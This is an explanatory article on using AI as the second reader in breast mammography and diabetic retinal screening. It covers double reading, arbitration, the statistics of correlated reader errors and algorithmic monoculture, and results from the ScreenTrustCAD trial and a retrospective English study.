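# Replacing the human second reader with AI in cancer and retinal screening

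## How screening images are read and how programmes are judged

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, to find a disease while treatment can still do the most good. Two large kinds of screening depend on someone looking at images. Breast screening uses mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to look for cancer. Diabetic eye screening uses photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes. England's breast programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high as thousands more cancers found* (2026). Its eye programme is about as big, with 2.23 million people attending in 2017–18, according to The Ophthalmologist's *Keeping an Eye on Diabetes* (2026).

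Nearly all screening images show nothing that needs treatment, but many European breast programmes have two people read every mammogram before deciding what happens next. This is called double reading. Artificial intelligence (AI) now replaces one of the two readers in trials and in some routine services, partly because of a shortage of radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading medical images. In some retinal screening, the AI's result is used without anyone looking at the photograph. Whether either change is good depends a lot on what the human readers were doing before.

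### A mammogram in a European programme

England invites women from 50 up to 71 for breast screening every three years. A radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above and one from the side. The first reader looks at them alongside any images from the woman's last visit and decides whether she can wait for her next routine invitation or should be called back for more tests, which is known as a recall. The readers are radiologists, breast clinicians and specially trained radiographers. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, timed 438,484 readings in Norway's programme and found a median of 25 seconds.

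Then the second reader does the same job, with or without sight of the first reader's opinion. A reader who cannot see it is "blinded". The English software has an option that masks the first opinion and shows only the word "Entered" in its place. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.12 million women at 43 English centres and found that the second reader was blinded for only about a third of them. In Scotland the second reader starts out blinded but may choose to look, as de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, describe. The choice makes a difference. When the first reader wanted a recall, Cooper and colleagues found that a blinded second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time and an unblinded one 33.0%. (Centres that blind their readers may differ in other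 ways too, so blinding may not explain the whole gap.)

If both readers see nothing suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a further human decision by a third reader or a panel. Norway arbitrates at a consensus meeting. Each reader scores each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion), and a score of 2 or more from either reader sends the case to the meeting.

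When both readers want a recall, some English centres recall the woman straight away, while others send every proposed recall to arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, compared one London centre of each type. With two human readers, 3.9% of cases needed arbitration at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and 11.3% at the centre that arbitrated all recalls.

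Arbitration mostly cuts recalls. Radiology Business reported that in a study of more than 805,000 English women, the first reader wanted to recall 4.76% and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, but only 4.08% were recalled after arbitration. The second reader flags more women, and the arbitrators then decide against recalling many of those flagged. This spares healthy women unnecessary recalls, but it can also dismiss a cancer that only one reader spotted.

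A recalled woman has further imaging. If cancer is still suspected, a clinician takes a small core of tissue with a needle (a biopsy) for a pathologist to examine. In Cooper and colleagues' data, about one in five recalled women turned out to have cancer.

In the United States, a single radiologist reads each mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman. Recall rates there are about 10–12% per round, compared with roughly 3–7% in organised European programmes, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025). The lack of an arbitration step is probably part of the reason, though the two systems differ in many other ways. American clinics also have no second reader for AI to replace, so the results of European AI trials do not apply to them directly. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* also raises this difficulty.

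### A retinal photograph in the English programme

Diabetic retinopathy starts when high blood sugar damages the small blood vessels of the retina. The vessels bulge, leak and close up. Later, fragile new vessels may grow, and these can bleed and destroy sight. People can have the disease for years without noticing, which is why programmes screen for it.

England invites people with diabetes to eye screening from the age of 12. The appointment takes about half an hour and includes a letter chart test, eye drops to widen the pupils, and photographs of each retina, as set out in *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements* (2025). Staff check image quality first. If they cannot get a usable photograph, the person has their eyes examined with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye.

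A usable photograph goes to a primary grader, who does not choose a grade directly. The grader records each abnormality on a form, and software applies fixed rules to turn the list into a grade. "R" grades describe the retina in general and "M" grades the macula, the central part used for detailed vision. The current rules are in *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2025):

| Grade | Typical findings | What happens next |
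|---|---|---|
| R0 | No retinopathy | Routine screening |
| R1 | Background changes, such as a few tiny bulges in the vessels | Routine screening |
| R2, lower risk | More than 20 small bleeds or bulges in one to three quarters of the retina | Digital surveillance: extra photographs and closer follow-up within the programme |
| R2, higher risk | More than 20 in every quarter, or beaded veins in at least two | Hospital eye service |
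| R3S | Advanced disease, treated and stable | Digital surveillance |
| R3A | Advanced disease, active | Urgent hospital referral |
| M1 | Deposits in the macula covering at least half the area of the optic disc | Surveillance or hospital |

People return for screening after 24 months if their last two results were clear, and after 12 months if they have R1 or have had only one clear result so far.

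Second reading works quite differently in diabetic eye screening than in breast screening. According to PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening software* (2016), the secondary grader sees the R1 cases but only a 10% quality sample of the photographs that the primary grader called clear, so only one person reads the other 90%. The flow chart in NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening* (2023) shows a similar arrangement, in which disagreements go to an arbitration grader and referable disease ends up with a senior referral outcome grader, who decides where the patient goes. Most second readings are therefore of eyes in which the primary grader saw something. If the primary grader misses the disease entirely, the next chance to catch it is usually the next appointment.

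Grades also differ between countries, which matters when comparing accuracy figures. The Scottish Diabetic Eye Screening Programme (2025) grades a single image centred on the macula, while England uses two fields per eye. An R2 in Scotland means milder disease than an R2 in England and leads to another photograph in six months.

### The measures, with 10,000 women

Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening once. The numbers below are round but close to the English data of Cooper and colleagues, where 10,000 screens led to about 409 recalls, with 86 cancers found by screening and 20 more diagnosed within three years.

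| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The recall rate is 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened, here 8. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer that the programme flags, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer that it clears, which is 9,580 out of 9,900, or about 96.8%.

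The 20 women in the lower left have interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Some are mistakes, in which the tumour was visible but the readers missed it. Others were hidden by dense tissue or grew after the mammogram. Programmes want few interval cancers because, as a group, they are more aggressive than cancers found at screening (*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, 2025).

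Sensitivity depends heavily on how long researchers follow participants and which cancers they count. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and included cancers found at the next screening round. Measured this way, two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48%. The longer follow-up lowered the figure by adding to the denominator many cancers that were barely visible, or did not yet exist, on the day of the mammogram. Sensitivity figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

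Breast screening is meant to reduce deaths from breast cancer, but deaths take many years to count. The NHS's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024) uses cancer detection as a substitute measure. However, some women are overdiagnosed, meaning that screening finds a slow-growing cancer that would never have harmed them and leads to treatment they did not need. Overdiagnosed cancers count among the 80 successes in the table, and nobody can tell which ones they are. If a new way of reading raises the detection rate from 8 to 9 per 1,000, the extra cancers may be dangerous ones caught early, harmless ones, or a mixture. A later fall in interval cancers is much better evidence that the extra detections were worthwhile. Yet of 11 breast screening guidelines covered in *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, all recommended tracking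 the recall rate and 10 the cancer detection rate, but only 7 the interval cancer rate.

Trials of AI often aim to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is no worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers estimate the difference between the methods along with its statistical uncertainty, and the new method passes if even the pessimistic end of that range stays inside the margin. Warren and colleagues used a margin of 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the 10,000-woman example, 5 points of sensitivity is 5 more missed cancers. Five points of specificity is 495 more healthy women recalled, which would more than double the recall rate. The same "5%" is a fairly tight limit in one column and an extremely loose one in the other, and Warren and colleagues themselves suggest that future studies consider separate margins. (In their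 own study the specificities were close, so the loose margin did not affect the result.)

### Why a rare disease makes errors hard to count

In the example above, 100 of the 10,000 women have the disease. A programme that cleared every woman without looking at her images would be right 99% of the time but miss all 100, so overall accuracy is useless as a measure.

If a method catches 80 of 100 cancers, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. To estimate it to within 1 point, researchers would need about 6,000 cancers, which would mean screening more than 600,000 women. Having both methods read the same images helps, because the comparison then depends only on the cases where they differ, although such cases are few.

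Even large screening studies have few cancers once the data are divided into groups. Warren and colleagues started with 50,000 women, but 25 of their 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers, and the subgroup imaged on Siemens machines had 35. De Vries and colleagues had 83,265 examinations but left interval cancers out of their analysis because each pair of readers had too few for a meaningful result.

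Individual readers are in an even worse position. An English reader must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, which at the rates above means about 50 women with cancer. The reader would encounter a type of error that affects one cancer in a hundred about once every two years, and might not hear of it until the interval cancer appeared, up to three years after the mammogram.

Retinal screening has the same problem with its most serious cases. In England in 2017–18, about 2.5% of those who attended were referred routinely, but only 0.4% were referred urgently.

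### From pixels to a verdict

A computer stores a mammogram as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Most image-reading AI feeds that grid into a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. In the common "convolutional" kind, the early steps check small patches for simple patterns such as an edge or a bright speck, and later steps combine these into larger ones, such as a mass with a spiky outline. The network's output is the AI score, a number for how suspicious the image is. The network acquires its patterns in training, when developers run it on past images with known outcomes and keep adjusting its internal numbers until cancers tend to score high and normal images low. The Google system that Warren and colleagues tested was trained on images of 76,142 women. It takes the four standard views, draws boxes around suspicious areas, scores each box, and uses the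 highest box score as the score for the whole case.

To turn scores into decisions, someone picks a threshold and the system flags every case that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women, so an AI's sensitivity depends on the threshold chosen. For the Google system, the developer used 10,000 past cases from each centre to choose a threshold that suited local recall rates.

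In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), the newer version of one commercial model gave its top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found and to 44.5% of the interval cancers. The second figure is the main reason to hope that AI can find cancers people miss. The other interval cancers scored lower, and some cancers score far below the threshold. These are confident errors, because nothing marks the cases as doubtful.

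### Four roles for the AI

An independent AI reader assesses the images without seeing the human's verdict, and its own verdict counts as one reading. It can replace the second human reader, with disagreements still going to arbitration, or it can be added as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an arrangement in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD that kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. A high enough AI score sent a case to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

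In detection support, a person reads the image with the AI's marks or scores on screen and makes the decision. This resembles unblinded double reading, because a reader who sees another opinion before deciding may lean towards it.

In triage, the AI's risk score determines how many people read the image. The Swedish MASAI trial sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The radiologists could also see the AI's output, so the trial tested triage and detection support together, and its results cannot be credited to either one alone.

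An autonomous AI produces a result that the clinic acts on without any person reading the image. American regulators first authorised this role in 2018, for retinal photographs. For breast imaging, *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, treats commercial AI only as an optional aid that radiologists may always overrule. But triage also becomes autonomous when the lowest-scoring mammograms skip human reading altogether, and AuntMinnie mentions a prospective study that did this.

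## What a second reader adds, and when two readers miss the same case

A second reader can only add cancers that the first reader missed. One who finds 90% of all cancers adds none if the first reader finds the same 90%. So the value of a second reader depends on how good that reader is and how often both readers miss the same cancers.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) treats mammogram reading as a problem in reliability engineering and splits the benefit of a second reader into two parts. One is redundancy. People have random lapses, and two people are less likely to both lapse on an image than one person is. The other is diversity. Each reader, human or machine, also has systematic weaknesses, and a partner with different weaknesses makes up for some of them. On this view, a machine that is much worse than a radiologist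 on most cancers could still be very useful if it is good at the ones radiologists find hardest.

### The chance that both readers miss

Let s1 and s2 be the sensitivities of the two readers. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given cancer is (1 − s1)(1 − s2). Usually, though, a tumour that is hard for one reader to see is also hard for the other, and the formula needs a second term:

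P(both miss) = (1 − s1)(1 − s2) + ρ√(s1(1 − s1)s2(1 − s2))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two readers' errors. It is zero if the errors are independent, positive if the readers tend to miss the same cancers, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The square root is the product of the two readers' standard deviations, so the second term is the covariance of their errors.

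Suppose a group of women has 800 detectable cancers, and the programme recalls a woman if either reader recommends it.

| Second reader, alongside a human at 75% | ρ | Missed by both | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 600 |
| Human at 75% | 0 | 50 | 750 |
| Human at 75% | 0.4 | 110 | 690 |
| AI at 80% | 0.2 | about 68 | about 732 |
| AI at 80% | 0.6 | about 123 | about 677 |

Working alone, the AI would find 640 cancers and the human 600. But the human and the AI in the last row together find 13 fewer cancers than the two humans with ρ = 0.4, so an AI that is more accurate than the second human can still be a worse second reader. With these sensitivities, the AI is the better choice only if its correlation with the first human is below about 0.5. A reader with a sensitivity of only 60%, but whose errors were independent of the first human's, would bring the total to 720, which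 is also more than the two humans find.

Two readers' errors can be correlated even if they never confer, because some cancers are harder to detect than others. Suppose 200 of the 800 cancers are hard and each human reader misses 73% of them, while the other 600 are easy and each misses 9%. Each reader's overall miss rate is then 25%. Two humans reading independently would both miss about 107 of the hard cancers and 5 of the easy ones, which nearly matches the ρ = 0.4 row.

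If the second human is replaced with an AI that finds every easy cancer but misses 80% of the hard ones, the AI and the remaining human both miss the same 117 cancers, slightly more than the two humans did. Tested alone, this AI has an overall sensitivity of 80%. A different AI that misses 20% of each kind would have the same sensitivity when tested alone, but only 40 cancers would be missed by both it and the human.

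Strigini and colleagues used made-up but realistic numbers to work through a similar case, in which the reader sees a computer's prompts. When they cut the computer's misses on easy cancers to a tenth, the share of cancers that the reader missed fell from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which were only a tenth of the total, lowered that share to 17.1%.

Many of the cancers in an AI's training images are known because a human reader spotted them. An AI that learns mainly from such cases may become excellent at finding cancers that people already find, which is less useful in a second reader. Including interval cancers in the training images should help.

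One reader study suggests that partners with similar sensitivity can differ in how much they add. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI acting as first reader had a sensitivity of 83.6%, and radiologists in the same role averaged 84.3%. A radiologist then read second and made the final decision. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. Either overlapping misses or the second readers' reactions to the AI's opinion could explain the gap, and the study design doesn't separate the two.

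### What human second readers find

The best evidence from England is *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), the study of 805,206 women cited earlier for its recall rates. Screening found 7,055 cancers, of which 627 (8.9%) were found only by the second reader. That is one extra cancer for every 1,284 second readings, or about nine hours of reading at Norway's median of 25 seconds each.

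The second readers also flagged 11,562 women whom the first reader had passed, so about one in 18 of these additional flags led to a cancer. After arbitration, the programme recalled about 6,000 fewer healthy women than the first readers alone would have done. (This slightly flatters double reading, because any cancer that the arbitrators wrongly dismissed drops out of the first reader's count.)

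The Dutch programme allows a cleaner comparison with the formula because it recalled a woman if either reader wanted to, without arbitration. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 screens, each read by a blinded pair from a team of 13 radiologists. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second added 82, an increase of 13%. The second reader also added 612 recalls, 530 of them in women without cancer, which raised false recalls from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 screens. That is between six and seven false recalls for each cancer the second reader added, compared with just under four for each cancer the first reader found.

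Under an either-reader rule, two readers who err on different women miss fewer cancers between them than two who err on the same women, but they also produce more false recalls. Pairing readers who err on different women is therefore much more attractive if a programme can weed out the extra flags.

The Dutch counts also give a rough estimate of ρ for real readers. The first reader missed 250 of the 866 cancers eventually found, and the second reader caught 82 of those, about a third. An independent second reader with the first reader's sensitivity of 71% would have caught about 178. If the two readers were equally sensitive, ρ is about 0.54. But that treats every interval cancer as detectable, and some were not visible at screening. If half of the cancers that both readers missed were impossible to see, ρ falls to about 0.37. Either way, two human readers are far from independent, and the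 AI has to be compared with a pair whose misses overlap.

An earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, found a smaller benefit. Eight radiologists formed 28 different pairs, and adding a second reader with a consensus discussion raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. If the two readers' misses had been independent, sensitivity would have reached 87%, though the same caution about invisible cancers applies. The choice of second reader mattered a great deal, as two specialised breast radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected. One cancer that the first reader had flagged was dismissed in the consensus discussion and later appeared as an interval cancer.

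Coolen and colleagues discuss Spanish work that found no statistically significant gain from a second reader. Detection was 4.2–4.8 per 1,000 with one reader and 4.6–5.2 with two. They attribute the disagreement with their own findings to differences between the programmes and to their larger sample. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, each extra cancer found by double reading cost about twice as much as the average cancer found by a single reader. ecancer's *AI performs comparably to human readers of mammograms* puts the usual increase in detection at 6 to 15%, and both large cohorts fall within that range.

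It is less clear how much the extra cancers matter. In the English cohort, 30.5% of those found only by the second reader were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the others. The invasive ones were smaller (14.2 mm on average against 16.7 mm), were less likely to be aggressive and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. The extra cancers in the Dutch study were also lower in grade. The second reader might be catching dangerous cancers earlier, or might be adding a disproportionate share of overdiagnosis. Neither study can settle this. As Coolen and colleagues point out, the studies also can't show how a radiologist would read without a colleague as a safety net.

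### Whether blinding makes the second reader more useful

If seeing the first opinion makes the second reader copy it, the two readers' errors become more correlated and the second reading is worth less. As described earlier, English second readers were more likely to agree with a proposed recall when they could see it. But seeing the first opinion made no visible difference when the first reader had passed a woman attending her first screen, a case where the second reader could still catch a missed cancer. Cooper and colleagues estimated that the second reader would flag 2.33% of these women if blinded and 2.32% if not.

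The overall results fit this. Centres with blinded second readers recalled slightly fewer women after arbitration (3.96% against 4.16%) and found about the same number of cancers (8.8 against 8.6 per 1,000, a difference well within chance). Blinding probably doesn't explain all of the gap in recalls, because the first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, and they had no earlier opinion to see. On these figures, blinding every second reader in the 2018 cohort would probably have added few cancers to the 627.

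By contrast, in a Dutch programme without arbitration, sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without, according to a comparison that Cooper and colleagues cite. There were also more benign biopsies with blinding. The English study is far larger, but it compares different centres, so a modest benefit from blinding remains possible.

How much one reader influences another also depends on who the two readers are. De Vries and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of Scottish readers on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.58, but individual pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. Pairs that agreed more did not find measurably fewer cancers, but with 712 cancers across 81 pairs, only a large effect would have shown up.

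An AI that reads independently cannot defer to a senior colleague. Its errors can still be correlated with the human reader's, but only because of the images themselves and how the AI was trained.

### One algorithm at every site

So far ρ has described the dependence between two readers of one woman's images, but there is also a second kind of dependence, across a whole programme. Cooper and colleagues' data came from 418 first readers and 420 second readers. They trained in different places and have different habits, so one may easily spot a type of cancer that another tends to miss. If a single AI replaces the second reader everywhere, every site gets the same strengths and weaknesses. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this contrast by comparing 1,258 human readers with one commercial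 algorithm on 1,200 mammograms.

Suppose 200 women a year have a cancer with some unusual appearance, about 1% of the cancers England's programme finds. If hundreds of different second readers miss this type a quarter of the time on average, they will miss about 50 a year, and rarely fewer than 38 or more than 62. Now suppose every site instead uses the same AI, which has a 25% chance of missing every case of this type and otherwise catches them all. The expected number of misses is still 50 a year, but the actual number will be either 0 every year or 200 every year. A trial with a few hundred cancers would include only a handful of this type, so the problem could easily go unnoticed.

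The remaining human reader can still find cancers that the AI misses. If the AI misses all 200 of these cancers and the human still finds 75% of them, the programme finds 150. Two humans with ρ = 0.4 would have found about 172, so the programme with the AI would miss roughly 22 more cancers a year until someone noticed the problem. This assumes that the human reads as carefully as before.

Repeated misses may be harder to notice with AI than with a radiologist. An audit can pick up a radiologist who keeps missing a certain kind of cancer, because colleagues do better on the same kind of case. When every site uses the same software, it has the same weakness at all of them, so comparing sites doesn't reveal the problem.

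The same cancer can also be missed in successive screening rounds. If both readers miss a woman's cancer, she will often get a different second reader at the next round when the readers are human. With AI, she gets the same system or its successor. The tumour will have grown, which helps, but the second reading is less independent of the previous one than it would be with a new human reader. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the general problem "outcome homogenization", in which the same individuals get bad results from every decision-maker because the decision-makers share a system or parts of one. In its experiments, sharing training data reliably made this worse. Buying a different product may therefore add less diversity than a programme expects if both developers trained on much the same images.

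Most of the theory about algorithmic monoculture, where everyone uses the same algorithm, comes from hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate for each member alone. That result doesn't carry over directly to screening, because employers compete for the same applicants, whereas a clinic that recalls a woman takes nothing away from another clinic.

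Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry is often overstated. In their simulations, a diverse set of algorithms beats a single one if the single one is merely as good as each of the others. But one system that pools the information from all of them does about as well as the diverse set or better, although they are unsure how practical this would be. They also argue that one system can make faults easier to find and remove, because outcomes trace back to a single source. For screening, the second half of that argument seems stronger than the first. Once someone has identified a fault, a developer can correct it everywhere at once, and nobody can do that with 400 radiologists. (Adjusting a threshold, as one NHS study had to do at its sites, is a simple case.)

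Finding the fault is different, and another part of Hedden and Raghavan's paper helps explain why. They model decision-makers who learn only about the options they choose, and show that separate groups discover a neglected good option more often than one group that shares all its information. Feedback in screening has a similar gap. A recalled woman gets a diagnosis within weeks, but a cancer that nobody flags stays unknown until it causes symptoms or the next screening round finds it. With varied readers, somebody is more likely to recall a woman with the neglected type of cancer.

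### Blind spots that people share

A second human reader differs less from the first than one might expect, because both learn from similar cases, follow the same guidelines and look at the same kind of image. Dense breast tissue is the obvious shared difficulty, since it appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do. *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms* notes that reading errors are reported more often in dense breasts. It also mentions a proposal to pair readers whose eyes search the image in complementary ways. Programmes rarely have the eye-movement data for this, and readers' search habits change with experience.

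An AI might find some of the cancers that human readers miss in dense breast tissue, but part of the difficulty is in the image itself. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found no notable difference between Google's AI and the first human reader across levels of breast density. This is reassuring about fairness, but it isn't evidence that the AI is especially good where human readers are weak.

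Fatigue is also commonly given as a reason two readers might miss the same case. If both go through a batch in the same order and tire towards the end, they will make mistakes on the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, by Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, tested a remedy in a randomised trial of about 1.2 million English women by having some second readers go through the batch in a different order. Performance did not decline as expected. Over about 40 mammograms, readers recalled fewer women without finding fewer cancers, according to NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*. An AI that never tires is still an advantage, but in batches of this length there seems to be no fatigue error for it to remove.

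The better argument for pairing AI with a human reader is that the two seem to miss different cancers. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two human readers with AI, the new pair detected 231 additional cancers but missed 40 that the original pair had found. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the cancers that only the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that only the human readers missed. That study included just 26 cancers, all chosen because the AI and the human readers had disagreed, so it cannot show how often both miss the same one.

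## AI as the second reader of mammograms

Researchers have tested an independent AI in working clinics as a direct replacement for the second human reader. They have also run old mammograms through an AI and calculated what would have happened if the AI had been the second reader, which is cheaper but relies on more assumptions.

### ScreenTrustCAD

The first large prospective test was ScreenTrustCAD, which ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, analysed 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. (58,344 were eligible, but the researchers left out 2,763 with breast implants because nobody had validated the software on such images.)

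Two blinded radiologists read every mammogram, as was already normal at the hospital, and so did an AI from the South Korean company Lunit. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. During the discussion, they could see the AI's score and its outlines of suspicious areas, which the original readers could not.

This is a paired design, in which the same women provide the results for every combination of readers, so chance differences between groups of women cannot affect the comparison. The researchers counted a cancer as one that two radiologists would have found if at least one of them had flagged it, and as one that the first radiologist plus AI would have found if either had flagged it.

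| Who reads | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist plus AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists plus AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 9% more, and recalled 4% fewer women. The non-inferiority margin was 15% fewer cancers, or about 37 of the 250 that two radiologists found. The researchers chose it because earlier work had found a gap of that size between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists. The margin was generous, but the result did not depend on it, because the lower end of the interval was just high enough to count as an improvement.

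Replacing the second radiologist with the AI gained 19 cancer detections and lost 8. The three readers together found 269 cancers and the two radiologists found 250, so only the AI found the other 19. The first radiologist and the AI found 261, so only the second radiologist found the other 8. This fits the idea that an AI's findings overlap less with a radiologist's than another radiologist's do, though 27 cancers is a small sample.

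The same subtraction explains how the swap could flag more women but recall fewer:

| Flagged only by | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second radiologist | 1,030 | 160 | 8 |
| The AI | 1,898 | 87 | 19 |

The radiologists in the consensus discussion dismissed 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged. Of the women they recalled from this group, more than one in five had cancer, compared with one in 20 of those recalled after a flag from the second radiologist alone.

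These discussions differed slightly from those that would follow a real swap. When only the AI had flagged a woman, the people discussing her case knew that two colleagues had already cleared her. Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss the case, and that the study therefore probably understates what the AI can find. After a real swap, only one colleague would have cleared her, and the discussion might lead to more recalls of women both with and without cancer.

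The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as the two radiologists and led to 47% fewer recalls. Radiologists would still discuss the cases it flagged, but nobody would look at the other 94% of mammograms. Although the totals were similar, the AI missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist had flagged. Keeping both radiologists and adding the AI found the most cancers, but it required 46% more consensus discussions and saved no readings.

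For every 100,000 women screened, replacing the second reader with AI would save 100,000 human readings and add 1,562 consensus discussions. Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, the added discussions would take up less than a tenth of the time saved.

It is unclear whether the AI, in finding extra cancers, was mostly catching dangerous ones early or adding to overdiagnosis. The number of invasive cancers rose from 195 to 200, and the number that were either larger than 2 cm or had spread to lymph nodes rose from 77 to 81, but these differences are too small to show which. Interval cancers can't be used to find out either, because every woman had all three readings and no group's results depended on one radiologist and the AI alone.

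The trial also took place in favourable conditions. The hospital used one make of mammography machine, its 11 radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience, and the researchers had picked Lunit's product because it performed best of three on Swedish images. Lunit also contributed funding. According to Karolinska Institutet (2023), a radiologist supported by AI has assessed the hospital's screening mammograms since June 2023.

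### Google's AI on old English mammograms

The retrospective phase of Kelly and colleagues' study covered more sites and followed the women for much longer. It used mammograms of 115,973 women from five English screening services, mostly taken in 2015 and 2016, and counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Of the 2,001 cancers, 876 were found at the original screening, 336 were interval cancers, and 789 were found at the next screening round. More than half of the cancers had therefore either been missed by the original readers and arbitrators or not yet developed.

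Against this demanding standard, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%, and it flagged 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images for comparison, the AI flagged 7.1% and the first reader 11.8%, with no loss of detection. Among women who had attended before, the AI flagged more than the human readers did.

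The AI also flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of the cancers found at the next screening round. This is the study's most promising result, but the AI did not always mark the right spot. It marked the correct breast in 88.0% of the interval cancers it flagged and the exact lesion in 58.1%, so it located the tumour in about one in seven of all interval cancers. Some of the remaining flags may have been due to chance, since a system that flagged 6.5% of women at random would also flag about 6.5% of future cancers.

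Kelly and colleagues then simulated the swap by replacing one of the two original readings with the AI's:

| | Two humans | One human plus AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total work, in single readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The figure in the first row falls by less than half because the AI could not process the images of about 9,000 further women, who would still need two human readers. The last row counts each arbitration read as five ordinary reads, based on an older study that timed arbitration reads at 132 seconds and ordinary reads at 25. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. In those services, using AI as the second reader would save time for radiographers and other readers but add arbitration work for a smaller, more specialised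 group.

In the simulation, replacing the second reader with AI gained 231 cancer detections and lost 40. High-risk cancers made up 215 of the gains and 35 of the losses. "High-risk" here includes every invasive cancer and every high-grade cancer still confined to the ducts. That covers most breast cancers, so the 35 were not necessarily unusually dangerous, but the losses were not mainly harmless cancers that a programme would be better off not finding.

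All these counts precede arbitration. A "gained" cancer would have reached the arbitrators, who might have dismissed it, as the Stockholm radiologists dismissed most of the cases that only the AI had flagged. The original arbitrators may also have dismissed some of the 40 "lost" cancers. The simulated rise in detection, from about 8.5 to 10.2 per 1,000 women, is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. In Warren and colleagues' companion study, real arbitrators reviewed cases like these.

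### What old records cannot show

The figure of 231 gained cancers is also uncertain because no woman was recalled on the AI's reading. Neither human reader had flagged these cancers, so nearly all of them must have been found later, as interval cancers or at the next round. Nobody knows what further tests would have found at the time. A biopsy might have confirmed a small cancer two years early, or the extra images might have looked normal and the woman would have been sent home.

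The study may also have understated the AI's accuracy. It counted a false alarm whenever the AI flagged a woman who had no cancer diagnosis in the next 39 months. Some of these women may have had a slow-growing cancer that further tests would have found, though finding it might have been overdiagnosis.

The record of who had cancer also depends partly on whom the human readers recalled, so a cancer that only the AI would have flagged may be diagnosed too late to be counted in the study.

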